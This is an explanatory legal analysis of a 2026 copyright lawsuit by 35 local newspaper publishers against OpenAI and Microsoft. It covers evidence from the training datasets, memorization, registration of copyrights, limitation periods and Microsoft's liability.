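But OpenAI also filtered the archive differently. C4's makers used mechanical rules. They dropped lines that did not end in punctuation, pages with fewer than five sentences, pages containing a word from a list of obscenities, and pages that software did not recognise as English. About 11% of the English text survived. OpenAI instead trained a program to give each page a score between 0 and 1 according to how closely it resembled WebText, Wikipedia and books. By the formula that Brown and colleagues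 published, a page's chance of being kept was:

(2 − score)⁻⁹

A page with a perfect score always stayed. A page scoring 0.9 had a 42% chance of staying, one scoring 0.5 had less than a 3% chance, and one scoring 0 had about a one in 500 chance. Filtering and removing duplicates reduced 45 terabytes of text to 570 gigabytes, a little over 1% of the original size.

No one outside OpenAI knows how local newspapers scored. The closest evidence comes from Gururangan and colleagues, who rebuilt the filter from OpenAI's description and tried it on 910,000 articles from American high school newspapers. Other things being equal, articles from an entirely rural county scored on average about seven percentage points lower than those from an entirely urban one, so rural local newspapers may have scored lower too. But ordinary professional news scored higher than the students' work. Among the students'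 opinion pieces, those about sports and national politics scored much higher than those about food or holidays. Longer articles also scored higher, so a full report of a high school football game may have had a better chance of passing the filter than a three-line notice of a pancake breakfast.

For the larger chains, the estimates could be far off and still suggest that OpenAI copied some of their articles. If OpenAI's filter had kept only one in ten of the estimated 300,000 pages, 30,000 would still have entered its dataset, without counting articles from other months. OpenAI then trained GPT-3 on about 40% of the filtered documents, which leaves roughly 12,000. It is very unlikely that none of Ogden's articles got through. For The New Mexican, the 334 tokens in C4 are very weak evidence, and its 15 or so pages in OpenWebText are better evidence.

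OpenAI has since acknowledged, in its September motion against the news plaintiffs, *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), that it used a filtered version of Common Crawl and that some of the pages "contained news articles." It acknowledges the same about datasets it built itself. It doesn't say which newspapers were in them, and it still refers to its "alleged" use of the news plaintiffs' works.

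#### Newer models

The publishers have much less evidence about models after GPT-3. OpenAI declined to describe how it built GPT-4's dataset, and the document it published with GPT-5 in 2025 contains little or nothing about data sources. The publishers believe that OpenAI kept using WebText, Common Crawl and similar collections. They also say that the number of parameters has "increased exponentially" with each version, but a model's size doesn't show whose articles its developer used, and they point out elsewhere in the complaint that OpenAI kept GPT-4's size secret.

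OpenWebText and C4 are both collections of web pages from the same decade, but they can differ widely in how much text they contain from the same publisher. AIM Media Indiana has about 600 times as many tokens in OpenWebText as in C4, although C4 is a far bigger dataset. Ogden has more than half the C4 total but doesn't appear in the OpenWebText table. Neither dataset is therefore a safe guide to the contents of a third one when we don't know how it was assembled. Both are also too old to contain anything the newspapers have published in the past seven years.

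OpenAI's newer models probably still learned from some local journalism, because a company that wants broad coverage of the web has little reason to start leaving it out. But this is an inference, and the publishers have no count to support it.

### Did anyone get past the paywalls?

The publishers don't identify any article that the companies copied from behind a paywall. They say that they use paywalls and other restrictions, but not which sites had them, when they were in place, or how a crawler got through. The token counts don't show whether paywalled articles were copied, because they don't separate free pages from subscriber-only pages.

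Some of the low counts may mean that paywalls worked. If a site showed visitors only two sentences before requiring a password, C4's five-sentence rule would have excluded the page. That might explain why C4 has almost nothing from a paper as large as the Santa Fe New Mexican. The site might also have been hard to crawl for technical reasons, or it might have told Common Crawl not to crawl it.

The older cases offer better evidence, though it concerns a different newspaper. The news plaintiffs say in a court brief that an OpenAI researcher told Greg Brockman, a company co-founder, about "a hack to get around nytimes paywall", according to PayAuthors' *News publishers' summary-judgment brief* (2026). They also say that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that AI companies should license paywalled content. If the message means what the news plaintiffs say it does, somebody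 at OpenAI at least knew how to get around one major paper's paywall. The local publishers would still have to show that OpenAI did something similar to them, and a method that worked on the Times's custom-built website might not have worked on the Casa Grande Dispatch's.

### No copied answer

The complaint contains no answer from ChatGPT or Copilot that copies an article by any of the 35 publishers. The publishers rely on examples from the older lawsuits, in which models sometimes reproduced hundreds of words of a news article verbatim. They say OpenAI has since withdrawn the versions of ChatGPT that did this, and that those versions "would likewise generate" near-verbatim copies of local articles if they were still available.

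OpenAI disputes the examples. In March 2026 it asked the court for the prompts behind a Times exhibit of copied answers, and for permission to question the consultant who worked on it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026)). The prompts matter because pasting in the first half of an article and asking for the rest is quite different from asking what happened at a council meeting.

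The publishers also cite a paper that only weakly supports their claim that language models memorize text. *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models* (van den Burg and Williams, 2021) reports experiments with images on variational autoencoders, a different kind of model. Its memorization score measures how much more probable an item becomes under a model when the training data includes it than when the data leaves it out. A high score shows that the item affected the model, but not that anyone can get the item back out, which is what the publishers mean by "retrievable copies". Other researchers have shown that language models sometimes do recite their training data, so the publishers are right on the general point.

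It is harder to establish how often this happens to an ordinary news article. OpenAI says its expert tried prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles from the news plaintiffs and found no copying in any of the more than 68,000 answers. It says experts for the Times, the Daily News group and Ziff Davis used more than 250 million prompts, along with models and settings that ordinary ChatGPT users don't have. By OpenAI's account, those experts extracted parts of fewer than 2.6% of the works, and on average less than 4.4% of each of those. OpenAI is summarizing its opponents' research here, and it has an interest in making the numbers look small.

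Even so, it makes the publishers' prediction look too confident. A test of any particular story in the Rye Record would most likely have found no copying at all. But if the models had memorized parts of just 1% of the group's estimated 300,000 pages, that would be 3,000 pages. The true rate for local news might well be lower than for the Times, because van den Burg and Williams note that a model is more likely to reproduce items that appear repeatedly in its training data. Other websites often copy famous articles, but few reprint local stories such as a report on the Boonville school budget.

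#### Retrieval

The publishers allege that ChatGPT Search, Deep Research and Copilot retrieve pages from their sites and repeat the text "oftentimes verbatim or in close paraphrase", without necessarily naming the newspaper or sending the reader to its site. OpenAI describes the same process as reading many sources and giving the user the key facts, with links. The retrieval allegation could be more valuable to the publishers than the one about training, because it covers new articles as well as the archives and doesn't depend on what was in the training data or what a model memorized.

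The publishers don't provide a good example, which would do much to settle which description is fairer. They explain the lack of memorized answers by saying that the old models are offline. They give much the same explanation for retrieval, where it is far less convincing because ChatGPT Search and Copilot were both available in June 2026, and the publishers say that the copying continues "to this day". Their lawyers could have asked either product about a story in that morning's Concord Monitor and printed the answer.

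The publishers may also have useful server logs. Websites normally log their visitors, and OpenAI's known crawlers identify themselves by name. If the newspapers or their hosting companies kept the logs, these could show how often the crawlers visited and which articles they requested, but not the answers ChatGPT then gave users. The complaint contains no such logs, so for now the retrieval claim rests on a general account of how the products work and on other publishers' tests.

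### What OpenAI's records could settle

OpenAI's own files could fill most of these gaps. Discovery would let the publishers search the actual training datasets, instead of stand-ins, for the web addresses of their roughly 400 outlets. The news plaintiffs, who have had access to the data, now say 10.8 million of their own articles were taken, PPC Land reported.

The local papers may have to fight in court to get a reliable search of OpenAI's data. In July 2026 the Times and the Daily News group asked the court to penalise OpenAI, alleging that it had misled them about what it could search. The New York Times (2026), itself a party to the dispute, reported that Steven Lieberman, a lawyer for the Daily News, said OpenAI had been "making misrepresentations to the court" for two years about its ability to search its training data and ChatGPT's past answers for the paper's content. If the lawyers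 are right, searching for the local papers' content should be technically simple. The search could also cover GPT-4 and later models, about which the publishers now know almost nothing.

The old models are offline, but records of their answers still exist. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million records of ChatGPT's output from before the company installed a filter to block the copying of books and news articles (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026)). These records are among the best places to check whether ChatGPT ever reproduced a local newspaper's article. Finding no copies would be less conclusive than finding one, because 88 million answers are a small part of what ChatGPT has produced and few users are likely to have asked about any one small town.

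The same searches could hurt some of the publishers. For now, all 35 can point to the group's 129 million tokens, but each must eventually prove that OpenAI copied its own work. A company whose articles did not turn up in any of OpenAI's datasets would lose its claim about training.

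## Why do only five of the 35 publishers claim copyright infringement?

Only five of the publishers are suing over works they have registered with the US Copyright Office. The other 30 also own the copyright in their staff's articles, but the owner of an American work generally can't sue for infringement until the Office has registered it. Most of the text the consultant found therefore falls outside the main claim. Ogden, which makes no infringement claim, owns the websites that account for 55% of the newspaper tokens in C4. The five publishers that claim infringement together account for about 6%.

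### The registration rule

Section 411(a) of the Copyright Act bars a suit over a US work until "registration of the copyright claim has been made." The US Supreme Court settled what that means in *Fourth Estate Public Benefit Corp. v. Wall-Street.com, LLC* (2019). Fourth Estate, a news organisation, had licensed articles to a website that kept them online after cancelling the licence. Fourth Estate applied to register the articles and sued before the Copyright Office had acted on the applications. The justices held unanimously that it had sued too soon. A copyright owner must wait until the Office registers the work or refuses to, and can sue in either case.

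The Supreme Court acknowledged that the wait for registration could last many months. It also held that an owner who registers can recover for earlier infringement. A publisher without a registration can therefore still sue once it has one, but registering late generally rules out statutory damages for copying that had already begun.

### Why small newspapers often don't register

For decades the Copyright Office has let newspapers register print issues in groups rather than article by article, and one application now covers up to a month of issues for $95. Websites had no equivalent until July 2024. Before then, a publisher would have had to submit a complete copy of its site for every day, according to the News/Media Alliance, the newspaper industry's main trade group. When The Intercept sued OpenAI in February 2024, Fortune (2024) pointed out that the New York Times could register its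 material in bulk, unlike digital publications. The Intercept's *Intercept v. OpenAI* (2024) described registration costs as "often prohibitive".

The Office set out the new option in a rule, *Group Registration of Updates to a News Website* (2024). For $95, a publisher can register everything new it put on one site in one calendar month. It sends an image of the home page for each day it published something, rather than the whole site. The registration covers an individual article only if the publisher fully owns it and first published it on that site, which excludes wire stories and reprints. Each application covers a single web domain.

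That last condition makes the option expensive for chains. If each of CherryRoad's roughly 102 outlets has its own site, registering them all would cost about $116,000 a year. A single small paper would pay $2,280 a year to register both its print edition and its website. The News/Media Alliance (2026) told the Copyright Office that some small publishers have profit margins of 2 or 3%. At 2%, a weekly with $500,000 in revenue makes $10,000 a year, so registering both would take nearly a quarter of its profit. In the same filing, the Missouri Press Association reported that some of its papers had stopped entering its annual contest to save the entry fee.

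The price is likely to rise. In March 2026 the Copyright Office proposed charging $350 for a month of website updates, then reduced the proposal to $275 in July after the industry objected, according to the News/Media Alliance's *Copyright Office Proposes a Lower Fee Increase for News Publishers*. The Office told Congress in its *Proposed Schedule and Analysis of Copyright Fees* (2026) that it hoped to introduce the new fees in the fall of 2026.

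Jeremy Gulban, CherryRoad's chief executive, was one of the objectors. On 1 May, less than eight weeks before CherryRoad joined the suit, he wrote that the company "must be able to register all of our copyrightable works efficiently." He didn't say whether it had registered any. Much of his letter matches those from Lee Enterprises and McClatchy word for word, so it is better evidence of the industry's lobbying than of CherryRoad's finances.

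Cost probably isn't the whole explanation. Ogden, the largest of the 35 companies, could presumably have afforded to register at least its bigger papers. Companies with the same parent have also made different choices. Two of the three plaintiffs owned by Newspapers of New England sue over registered works, while the third, Newspapers of Massachusetts, does not. Of the five plaintiffs based in Cape Girardeau, Missouri, only Concord Publishing House has registered works in the suit.

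Most of the industry hasn't routinely registered its work. The News/Media Alliance said in May 2026 that the Office had registered more than 1,500 applications under the website option. Each covers one month of one site, so the total is equivalent to about 70 websites registering every month since the option began. Before AI companies began copying news in bulk, a small weekly had little reason to prepare for a federal lawsuit over a school board story.

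### The five, and the two that stand out by their absence

| Registered publisher | Best-known paper | Tokens in C4 | Rough number of pages in C4 | Tokens in OpenWebText |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspapers of New Hampshire | Concord Monitor | 2,346,200 | 5,500 | 142,467 |
| Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, Inc. | Arkansas Democrat-Gazette | 2,096,772 | 4,900 | 138,144 |
| Concord Publishing House | Southeast Missourian | 1,976,747 | 4,600 | Not listed |
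| H.S. Gere & Sons | Daily Hampshire Gazette | 1,207,887 | 2,800 | 106,853 |
| The New Mexican Inc. | Santa Fe New Mexican | 334 | Less than 1 | 14,848 |
| All five | | 7,627,940 | 18,000 | 402,312 |
| Share of the total for all publishers | | 5.9% | 5.9% | 11.9% |

The five publishers' share is larger in OpenWebText, at about 12% of the newspapers' tokens, but that is only about 400 pages. Even these figures may overstate what they can sue over, because the consultant's count includes any articles they never registered.

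If Ogden had registered its articles, the infringement claims would cover about ten times as much text. The five companies' own claims would be no stronger, but OpenAI and Microsoft would face claims over far more works, which would put much more pressure on them to settle.

Eagle Urban Media's absence is harder to explain. In the Richner Communications complaint, the publishers say that the company, which publishes the Brooklyn Daily Eagle, "owns registered copyrighted works." Yet they don't name it in Count I or attach a list of its registrations, as they do for the other five. Eagle Urban Media has 1,275,691 tokens in C4, slightly more than H.S. Gere and thousands of times more than The New Mexican. The publishers don't say why they left it out. Perhaps its registrations cover the wrong years, or its paperwork wasn't ready. It may also be an oversight, given the mistakes elsewhere in the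 complaint.

### Registered in print, copied from the web

The five companies' registrations for the years that WebText and C4 cover are probably for printed newspapers, because the Copyright Office didn't create its option for registering websites until 2024. OpenAI collected web pages, so the companies need to connect what they registered with what OpenAI allegedly copied.

In one paragraph of the Richner Communications complaint, the plaintiffs say that the five companies routinely put articles from their print editions, including older editions, on their websites, and that the web versions are "substantially the same". The legal reasoning is sound because copyright protects the reporter's words wherever they appear, so someone who copies the web version of a registered article has copied the registered article. The Copyright Office has similarly explained that a newspaper's registration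 also protects the same content in its mobile app.

But the connection fails for an article that never appeared in print, and it may also fail for one that appeared online first. The Copyright Office says that the registration of a collective work, such as a newspaper issue, automatically excludes any previously published article. If the Concord Monitor posted a story on Tuesday evening and printed it on Wednesday morning, OpenAI could argue that the registration for Wednesday's paper doesn't cover it. Many newspapers now publish online first. The publishers don't say which version usually came first, and this could determine how many of the five companies' articles remain in the case.

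### What the five have to prove

To prove direct infringement, a plaintiff must show that it owns a valid copyright in the work and that the defendant copied the work's protected expression. It doesn't have to prove that the defendant knew the copying was wrong, although the defendant's state of mind can affect damages.

When the Copyright Office registers a month of website updates as a group, it doesn't examine every article, and it warns that the publisher has the burden of proving that it owns the individual pieces. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette would have to identify the articles it is suing over and show that its employees wrote them or that it acquired the rights. It would also have to match each article to a registration and to a copy in OpenAI's files.

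The publishers divide the copying in Count I into several acts, and their evidence is much better for the early ones.

#### Building the datasets

The token counts are most directly relevant to this act, because OpenAI copied every article that ended up in one of its datasets. It makes no legal difference whether OpenAI scraped the newspaper's site or downloaded someone else's archive, and the publishers allege both.

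The five publishers had an estimated 18,000 pages in C4. If OpenAI's filter kept one in ten of those pages, about 1,800 would have entered its dataset from that month's crawl alone.

#### Copying during training

The publishers also allege that the companies infringed by storing, processing and reproducing the datasets on Microsoft's supercomputers. This claim probably covers fewer articles, because OpenAI didn't train GPT-3 on everything in its datasets.

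Under the Copyright Act, a reproduction counts as a copy only if it lasts for "more than transitory duration". In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), the federal appeals court that covers New York ruled that data kept in a buffer for no more than 1.2 seconds didn't meet that test. OpenAI could argue the same about text that passes briefly through a processor during training, but it would have difficulty doing so about a dataset that sat on Microsoft's storage systems for weeks.

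#### The model as a copy

The most ambitious theory in Count I is that a model that has memorized articles is itself an infringing copy, so the companies infringe again whenever they store or reproduce the model. If a court agreed, it could order OpenAI to change or destroy the model, whereas deleting a dataset would leave the finished models in use.

Congress defined "copies" broadly enough to make the theory plausible. A copy is an object in which a work is fixed "by any method now known or later developed" and from which people can perceive or reproduce it, if necessary with a machine. A compressed music file is a copy of a song even though it is stored as numbers. A language model is harder to fit within this definition because, unlike a music file that always plays the same song, it can reproduce only a small part of its training text, and sometimes only after a great deal of prompting.

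American judges have treated the theory differently. In 2023 Judge Vince Chhabria in San Francisco dismissed as "nonsensical" a claim that Meta's language models were themselves adaptations of the books they had learned from. In 2024 his colleague William Orrick let artists proceed with a claim that the image generator Stable Diffusion contained their pictures in mathematical form. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that the training was fair use even assuming the company's models held compressed copies of the authors' books, so he did not have to decide whether they did.

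Two European courts then reached opposite results a week apart. On 4 November 2025 the High Court in London ruled in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" under British law, because the model didn't store or reproduce Getty's photographs. On 11 November a regional court in Munich ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, the German music rights society. It found that OpenAI's models had memorized the lyrics of nine German songs and output them in response to simple prompts. It held that the lyrics' presence in the models' parameters was itself a reproduction.

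The two European decisions are easier to reconcile than their outcomes suggest. The London case involved a model that had learned from pictures without storing them, while the Munich case involved a model that could reproduce song lyrics. Neither decision binds Judge Stein, but together they suggest a sensible rule that a model is a copy only of the training material it can reproduce.

On that approach, the five registered publishers would still need text that a model had reproduced from a registered article. So far they have none, and they plead this part of Count I "on information and belief".

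#### Answers to users

The last two acts in Count I are the answers that ChatGPT and Copilot gave to users. Here too, the publishers have examples only from newspapers other than those of the five.

The companies could also dispute who made the copy. In the *Cartoon Network* case, the appeals court held that the customer who pressed "record" on a remote video recorder, not the cable company that owned the machine, made the recording. OpenAI could argue that a user who pastes in half an article and asks for the rest likewise makes the copy. The argument is less convincing when a user asks an ordinary question and ChatGPT selects which articles to retrieve and what to repeat from them.

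When ChatGPT retrieves a page, it copies the text even if its answer only paraphrases it. The publishers describe that copying earlier in the Richner Communications complaint, but in Count I they mention only the answers. They would do better to plead retrieval as a separate act of copying, because server logs could help prove it and they wouldn't need to show that ChatGPT repeated an article word for word. The five companies would also have to keep registering new issues, since retrieval mostly concerns recent news.

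### Could the other publishers register and join later?

The other 30 publishers could probably add infringement claims later, at least for some articles. The publishers reserve the right to revise or add to their lists of works if discovery shows that OpenAI and Microsoft copied "additional registered works of any Publishers". Eagle Urban Media could add claims at once if its registrations cover the copied articles. The others would have to register their articles first.

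Judges have disagreed about whether a plaintiff that sued for infringement before registering its work can register and amend its complaint, or must file a new suit. The 30 companies don't have this problem because they haven't yet sued for infringement. They could register their works and then ask Stein to let them add the claim. If he refused, or if the case were on hold, they could file a new suit in the same court. They would have to move quickly, because the three-year limit on copyright claims keeps running while they wait for the Copyright Office.

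Registering an old archive is harder than registering new material each month. The website option requires images of the home page from each day, and few small papers are likely to have kept those for April 2019. A publisher can use the Copyright Office's standard application instead, but registering the roughly 166,000 Ogden pages in C4 that way would be slow.

The practical course would be to wait for discovery on the claim about removed bylines and notices, which all 35 publishers bring, because it should show which of their articles OpenAI has. Ogden could then register a few hundred of its own and pay extra for faster processing. The News/Media Alliance puts the fee for expedited handling at $800, with an increase to $1,100 proposed. Even a handful of rushed applications would be a serious expense for a three-person paper like The Rye Record.

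## Did the publishers sue too late?

Federal law gives a copyright owner three years to sue. The publishers filed on 24 June 2026, in time to sue over anything OpenAI and Microsoft copied on or after 24 June 2023. But almost all their evidence concerns older copying, for GPT-2 and GPT-3. They can still sue over that copying if they didn't know about it before June 2023 and had no good reason to know. The New York Times overcame the objection that it had sued too late in 2025, and the local publishers will probably do the same early in their case. Later, they could have more trouble than the Times, because ChatGPT was already famous by June 2023.

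### When the three years begin

Section 507(b) of the Copyright Act requires a plaintiff to sue "within three years after the claim accrued." The limit applies to all three counts, because the ban on removing copyright information is in the same title of federal law. Congress didn't say when a claim accrues, and there are two competing rules. Under the injury rule, the three years start when the defendant infringes. Under the discovery rule, they start when the owner discovers the infringement, or should have discovered it with reasonable care.

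Suppose OpenAI copied a Concord Monitor article in 2019 and the paper had no way of finding out until 2024. The paper lost its claim in 2022 under the injury rule, but has until 2027 to sue under the discovery rule.

The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, uses the discovery rule. Judge Chin (2026) wrote in *Hayden v. Koons* that ten other federal appeals courts do too. The defendant must prove that the owner should have known about the infringement. In a photographer's lawsuit against a shoe designer, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit (2024) refused to make an exception for "sophisticated" owners who are used to finding and suing infringers.

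In *Warner Chappell Music, Inc. v. Nealy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a copyright owner who sues in time under the discovery rule can recover damages even for infringements more than three years before the lawsuit. *The Supreme Court Finds Against 3-Year Limit on Copyright Damages*, from IP & Media Law Updates, explains that the Second Circuit had previously limited damages to those three years. The ruling could allow the five registered publishers to recover damages for copying from 2019 or earlier.

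But the justices only assumed that the discovery rule was correct. In June 2025 they declined to settle the question when the shoe designer appealed, as Bloomberg Law reported in *High Court Again Declines to Decide Copyright Discovery Rule* (2025). If they adopted the injury rule while the publishers' case was still open, the publishers would probably lose their claims over everything copied before 24 June 2023.

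### Why the Times's older claims survived

OpenAI asked Judge Stein to dismiss the claims by the Times and the Daily News group about the training data for GPT-2 and GPT-3. The Times had sued on 27 December 2023, so OpenAI needed to show that the paper should have discovered the copying before 27 December 2020. For the Daily News group, the cutoff was 30 April 2021.

OpenAI argued that the use of the newspapers' work was "common knowledge" by 2020. It pointed to a May 2020 article on Microsoft's website about AI models that learn from billions of public web pages. It also cited a November 2020 Times story in which Cade Metz wrote that OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on nearly a trillion words from blogs, social media and the rest of the internet.

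Stein rejected the argument in April 2025, in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025). He found that OpenAI hadn't explained why the newspapers would have known about the Microsoft article, and that neither article would have told them OpenAI had copied their own work. He added that copyright owners have no general duty to police the internet, and that being a sophisticated publisher did not create such a duty for the Times. At that stage, he could dismiss a claim as late only if the lateness was clear from the complaint and facts beyond dispute. He left open the possibility that discovery would show the publishers had known earlier.

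OpenAI does not appear to have found any evidence it considered decisive that the news plaintiffs sued too late. In its September 2026 summary judgment motion against them, OpenAI argues fair use, implied permission and flaws in the DMCA claims. It doesn't argue that they sued too late or cite section 507(b), which sets the deadline for copyright suits. It may still raise the issue at a trial.

Stein's ruling is less helpful to the local publishers than it first appears. He relied partly on the newspapers' allegation that OpenAI "became a household name" when it released ChatGPT in November 2022. That was nearly two years after the Times's cutoff date, but about seven months before the local publishers'.

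### What could a local publisher have known by June 2023?

Most of the events in this table are in the publishers' own complaint or its footnotes.

| Date | What became public | What a local publisher could have learned |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's paper on GPT-2 | OpenAI had trained the model on web pages linked from Reddit |
| 2019 | OpenWebText | Anyone could search a reconstruction of that training data |
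| May to July 2020 | GPT-3 and the paper describing it | The training data included Common Crawl and an enlarged WebText |
| November 2020 | The Times's story about GPT-3 | OpenAI had used text from across the internet |
| 2021 | A study of C4 | Researchers had documented the contents of a dataset made from Common Crawl |
| November 2022 | ChatGPT | OpenAI had a product that soon had 100 million users |
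| March 2023 | OpenAI's report on GPT-4 | OpenAI would not describe the model's training data |
| April 2023 | The Washington Post's searchable list of websites in C4 | A publisher could look up its own site, though Google had made C4 |
| **24 June 2023** | **Three years before the publishers sued** | |
| December 2023 | The Times's lawsuit | A major newspaper was accusing OpenAI of copying its articles |

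The publishers respond that OpenAI hid what it was doing. In paragraph 117 of the Richner Communications complaint, they say OpenAI's secrecy "effectively made it impossible" for copyright owners to find out whether it had used their works. They say they discovered the copying only "years later", without giving a date. In paragraph 118, they add that OpenAI stopped disclosing meaningful information about its datasets when it released GPT-3 in May 2020.

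That describes GPT-4 fairly, but not GPT-3. Ten paragraphs later, the publishers list GPT-3's training datasets, citing OpenAI's own paper. OpenAI was even more open about GPT-2. It posted a sample of WebText on GitHub, a site for sharing code and data, according to allegations that Stein summarised in *Ziff Davis et al. v. OpenAI et al* (2025). Ziff Davis says it found hundreds of its articles in the sample. The local publishers do not mention searching it for theirs.

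#### OpenAI's best argument

The publishers built their case mainly from OpenWebText and C4, which were both public long before June 2023. They call the work on Common Crawl a "straightforward analysis", so OpenAI could reasonably ask why they didn't do it sooner. By early 2023, ChatGPT's fame gave any newspaper a reason to wonder what OpenAI had trained it on, and programmers had already sued over the use of their code to train an AI system.

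The publishers' wording could also hurt them. To prove that the companies infringed deliberately, they say examples of infringement after ChatGPT's release were "widely publicized", including lawsuits from 2023. That publicity might also have warned the newspapers. The publishers describe ChatGPT, too, as one of the fastest-adopted consumer products in history. In *Hayden v. Koons*, an artist made similar statements about the defendant's fame, and the Second Circuit used them against him, noting that plaintiffs are bound by what they say in their complaints.

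The appeals court decided that case four weeks after the publishers sued. In 1988 Michael Hayden, an American artist in Rome, sold a Styrofoam sculpture of a snake to a company co-owned by Ilona Staller, an adult-film star and politician. The artist Jeff Koons then posed on it with Staller for a series of works that caused a sensation at the 1990 Venice Biennale. Hayden said he learned of the works in 2019, and sued in 2021. Nobody disputed that he had been unaware of the infringement, but the court ruled that he sued too late because a reasonably careful owner with his ties to Staller and the Italian art world would have found out sooner.

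Chin wrote that a defendant doesn't have to prove that the copyright owner saw the facts that should have alerted him. That weakens one of Stein's reasons for rejecting OpenAI's argument in 2025, namely that OpenAI had not explained how the Times would have known about the Microsoft article. OpenAI would have to show that a reasonable publisher in the McCook Gazette's position should have discovered the copying, but not that anyone at the Gazette had read the GPT-3 paper.

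#### The publishers' best argument

Knowing that OpenAI had trained on huge amounts of web text is different from knowing that it had copied the Rye Record. Stein drew this distinction in the Times case, and it applies even more strongly to a paper with three employees. A publisher that found its site in C4 in April 2023 would have learned that Google had copied its articles, but not whether OpenAI had.

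*Hayden v. Koons* also helps the publishers. Under that decision, the limitations period starts when a careful owner would have found the infringement, not when the owner should have started asking questions. Even if ChatGPT's launch should have prompted the publishers to investigate, they would have needed time to find an answer, and OpenAI was refusing to describe GPT-4's training data. The court also said it did not expect owners to "scour the news, comb through the internet, or keep apprised of pop culture." Hayden had ignored works that showed his own sculpture and had been famous for nearly 30 years. The publishers had about seven months between ChatGPT's launch and the cutoff, and they had no list of the articles used to train it.

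OpenAI would also face an awkward choice. To prove that a search of OpenWebText or C4 would have revealed the copying, it would have to treat those datasets as good evidence of what it copied, which is the inference the publishers want the court to draw. Defendants can argue both that they didn't copy something and that the plaintiff should have noticed if they did, but a jury may not find the two arguments convincing together.

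The publishers have the better argument about GPT-3 and GPT-4. The question is harder for GPT-2, because so much about its training data was public by 2019. A judge might still hesitate to expect a small weekly paper to search a research dataset for its own stories.

Private records could matter more than any of these publications. In IP Update's *It's a wrap* (2026), the lawyer Vincent Li advises defendants to gather evidence of the owner's professional relationships and exposure to the media. People who run newspapers follow the news as part of their job, and OpenAI could ask for their emails. A message from early 2023 in which an editor complained that OpenAI had used the paper's archive would be powerful evidence against that publisher, but not necessarily against the other 34.

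### Which copying is recent enough under either rule?

Each new act of infringement starts its own three-year clock, a principle the Supreme Court confirmed in *Petrella v. Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer* (2014). The publishers allege that the companies kept feeding new material into their models "over and over and over again." If they can prove it, the five registered publishers can sue over these acts no matter what they knew in 2023:

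- copying registered articles to train a model on or after 24 June 2023, even if OpenAI took them from an old dataset, because it would have had to make new copies;
- retrieving a registered article for ChatGPT or Copilot since that date;
- giving a user an answer since that date that reproduces protected text from a registered article.

Any copying of an article first published after 24 June 2023 is also recent enough, because nobody could have copied it earlier. But keeping an old dataset on a server probably doesn't restart the time limit for suing, because copyright covers acts such as copying and distributing a work, not merely possessing a copy.

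The publishers' claims are safest for copying after the cutoff, but their evidence for that period is weakest because the consultant's counts stop at 2019. Even GPT-4 came out three months before the cutoff, so its original training is also too old under the injury rule. The older cases may not help much soon either, since Stein has paused the part of Ziff Davis's suit that covers newer models.

The time limit is also less certain for the 30 publishers that sue only over removed bylines and notices. In *Hayden v. Koons*, the Second Circuit said it remains an "open question" whether each DMCA violation starts a new period to sue, as each infringement does. The federal appeals court for the western states said it does not, in a 2019 case about the DMCA's separate ban on circumvention. In 2021 a judge in Manhattan reported finding no court that had applied that rule to removal claims. If Stein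 followed the western court, OpenAI could argue that the time limit for later removals also ran from one early discovery. These 30 publishers have the most to lose because they have no infringement claims to pursue if their removal claims are too late.

### Could an earlier class action have paused the clock?

Under a 1974 Supreme Court rule, a class action pauses the three-year limit for everyone in the proposed class, including people not named in the suit, at least until a judge refuses to approve the class or narrows it to exclude them. If a court decided that the publishers' three years began with ChatGPT's release in November 2022, a pause of about seven months would be enough to make their suit timely.

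The earlier newspaper lawsuits don't help the publishers, because the Times and the Daily News group sued only for themselves. The class actions in the multidistrict litigation concern authors. The Authors Guild (2026), which is leading one of them, describes the case as an attempt to hold the companies liable for infringing "the authors' copyrights". A newspaper company that owns articles by its staff would not normally belong to such a class. The publishers would need to find an early complaint against OpenAI with a class broad enough to include anyone whose work was in the training data. In their own complaint, they don't mention a pause in the time limit for suing.

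Without one, the latest possible deadline for older copying is probably 27 December 2026, the third anniversary of the Times's lawsuit, because a newspaper would struggle to argue that it had no reason to investigate OpenAI after such a prominent case. The publishers filed about six months before that date. The 30 that have not claimed infringement would be less secure if they added that claim later. Federal rules sometimes treat a new claim about the same events as if the plaintiff had filed it with the original complaint, so they could try to keep the June 2026 date by amending this case, but not by filing a separate lawsuit.

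## What is Microsoft accused of?

The five registered publishers accuse Microsoft of infringing their copyrights in two ways. In Count I, they say Microsoft directly copied their articles, both on its supercomputers and in Copilot's answers. In Count II, they say Microsoft is also vicariously liable for OpenAI's copying, because it profited from that copying and could have stopped it. They have plenty of evidence that Microsoft gained from its partnership with OpenAI, but much less evidence that it controlled what OpenAI copied.

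The New York Times and the Daily News group also tried a third theory, contributory infringement, which the local publishers left out.

| Theory | What the plaintiff must show about Microsoft | Does knowledge matter? | In this suit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct infringement | It copied, distributed or displayed the articles itself | Not for liability | Count I |
| Vicarious infringement | It could control OpenAI's infringement and benefited directly from it | Not for liability | Count II |
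| Contributory infringement | It intended its service to be used for infringement | Yes, but knowledge alone is not enough | No |

### The partnership

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and about $12 billion more later. In the Richner Communications complaint, the publishers give two accounts of what Microsoft got in return. Early on, they say Microsoft will receive 75% of the profits of OpenAI Global, one of the OpenAI companies, until it has recovered its investment, and will then own 49%. Near the end, they put Microsoft's stake at about 27%. The first account closely matches the New York Times's older complaint and seems to date from before OpenAI's 2025 restructuring.

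The terms changed again in April 2026, when the two companies dropped revenue-share payments and made Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's intellectual property non-exclusive, according to PPC Land (2026). The publishers' complaint, filed two months later, does not mention these changes.

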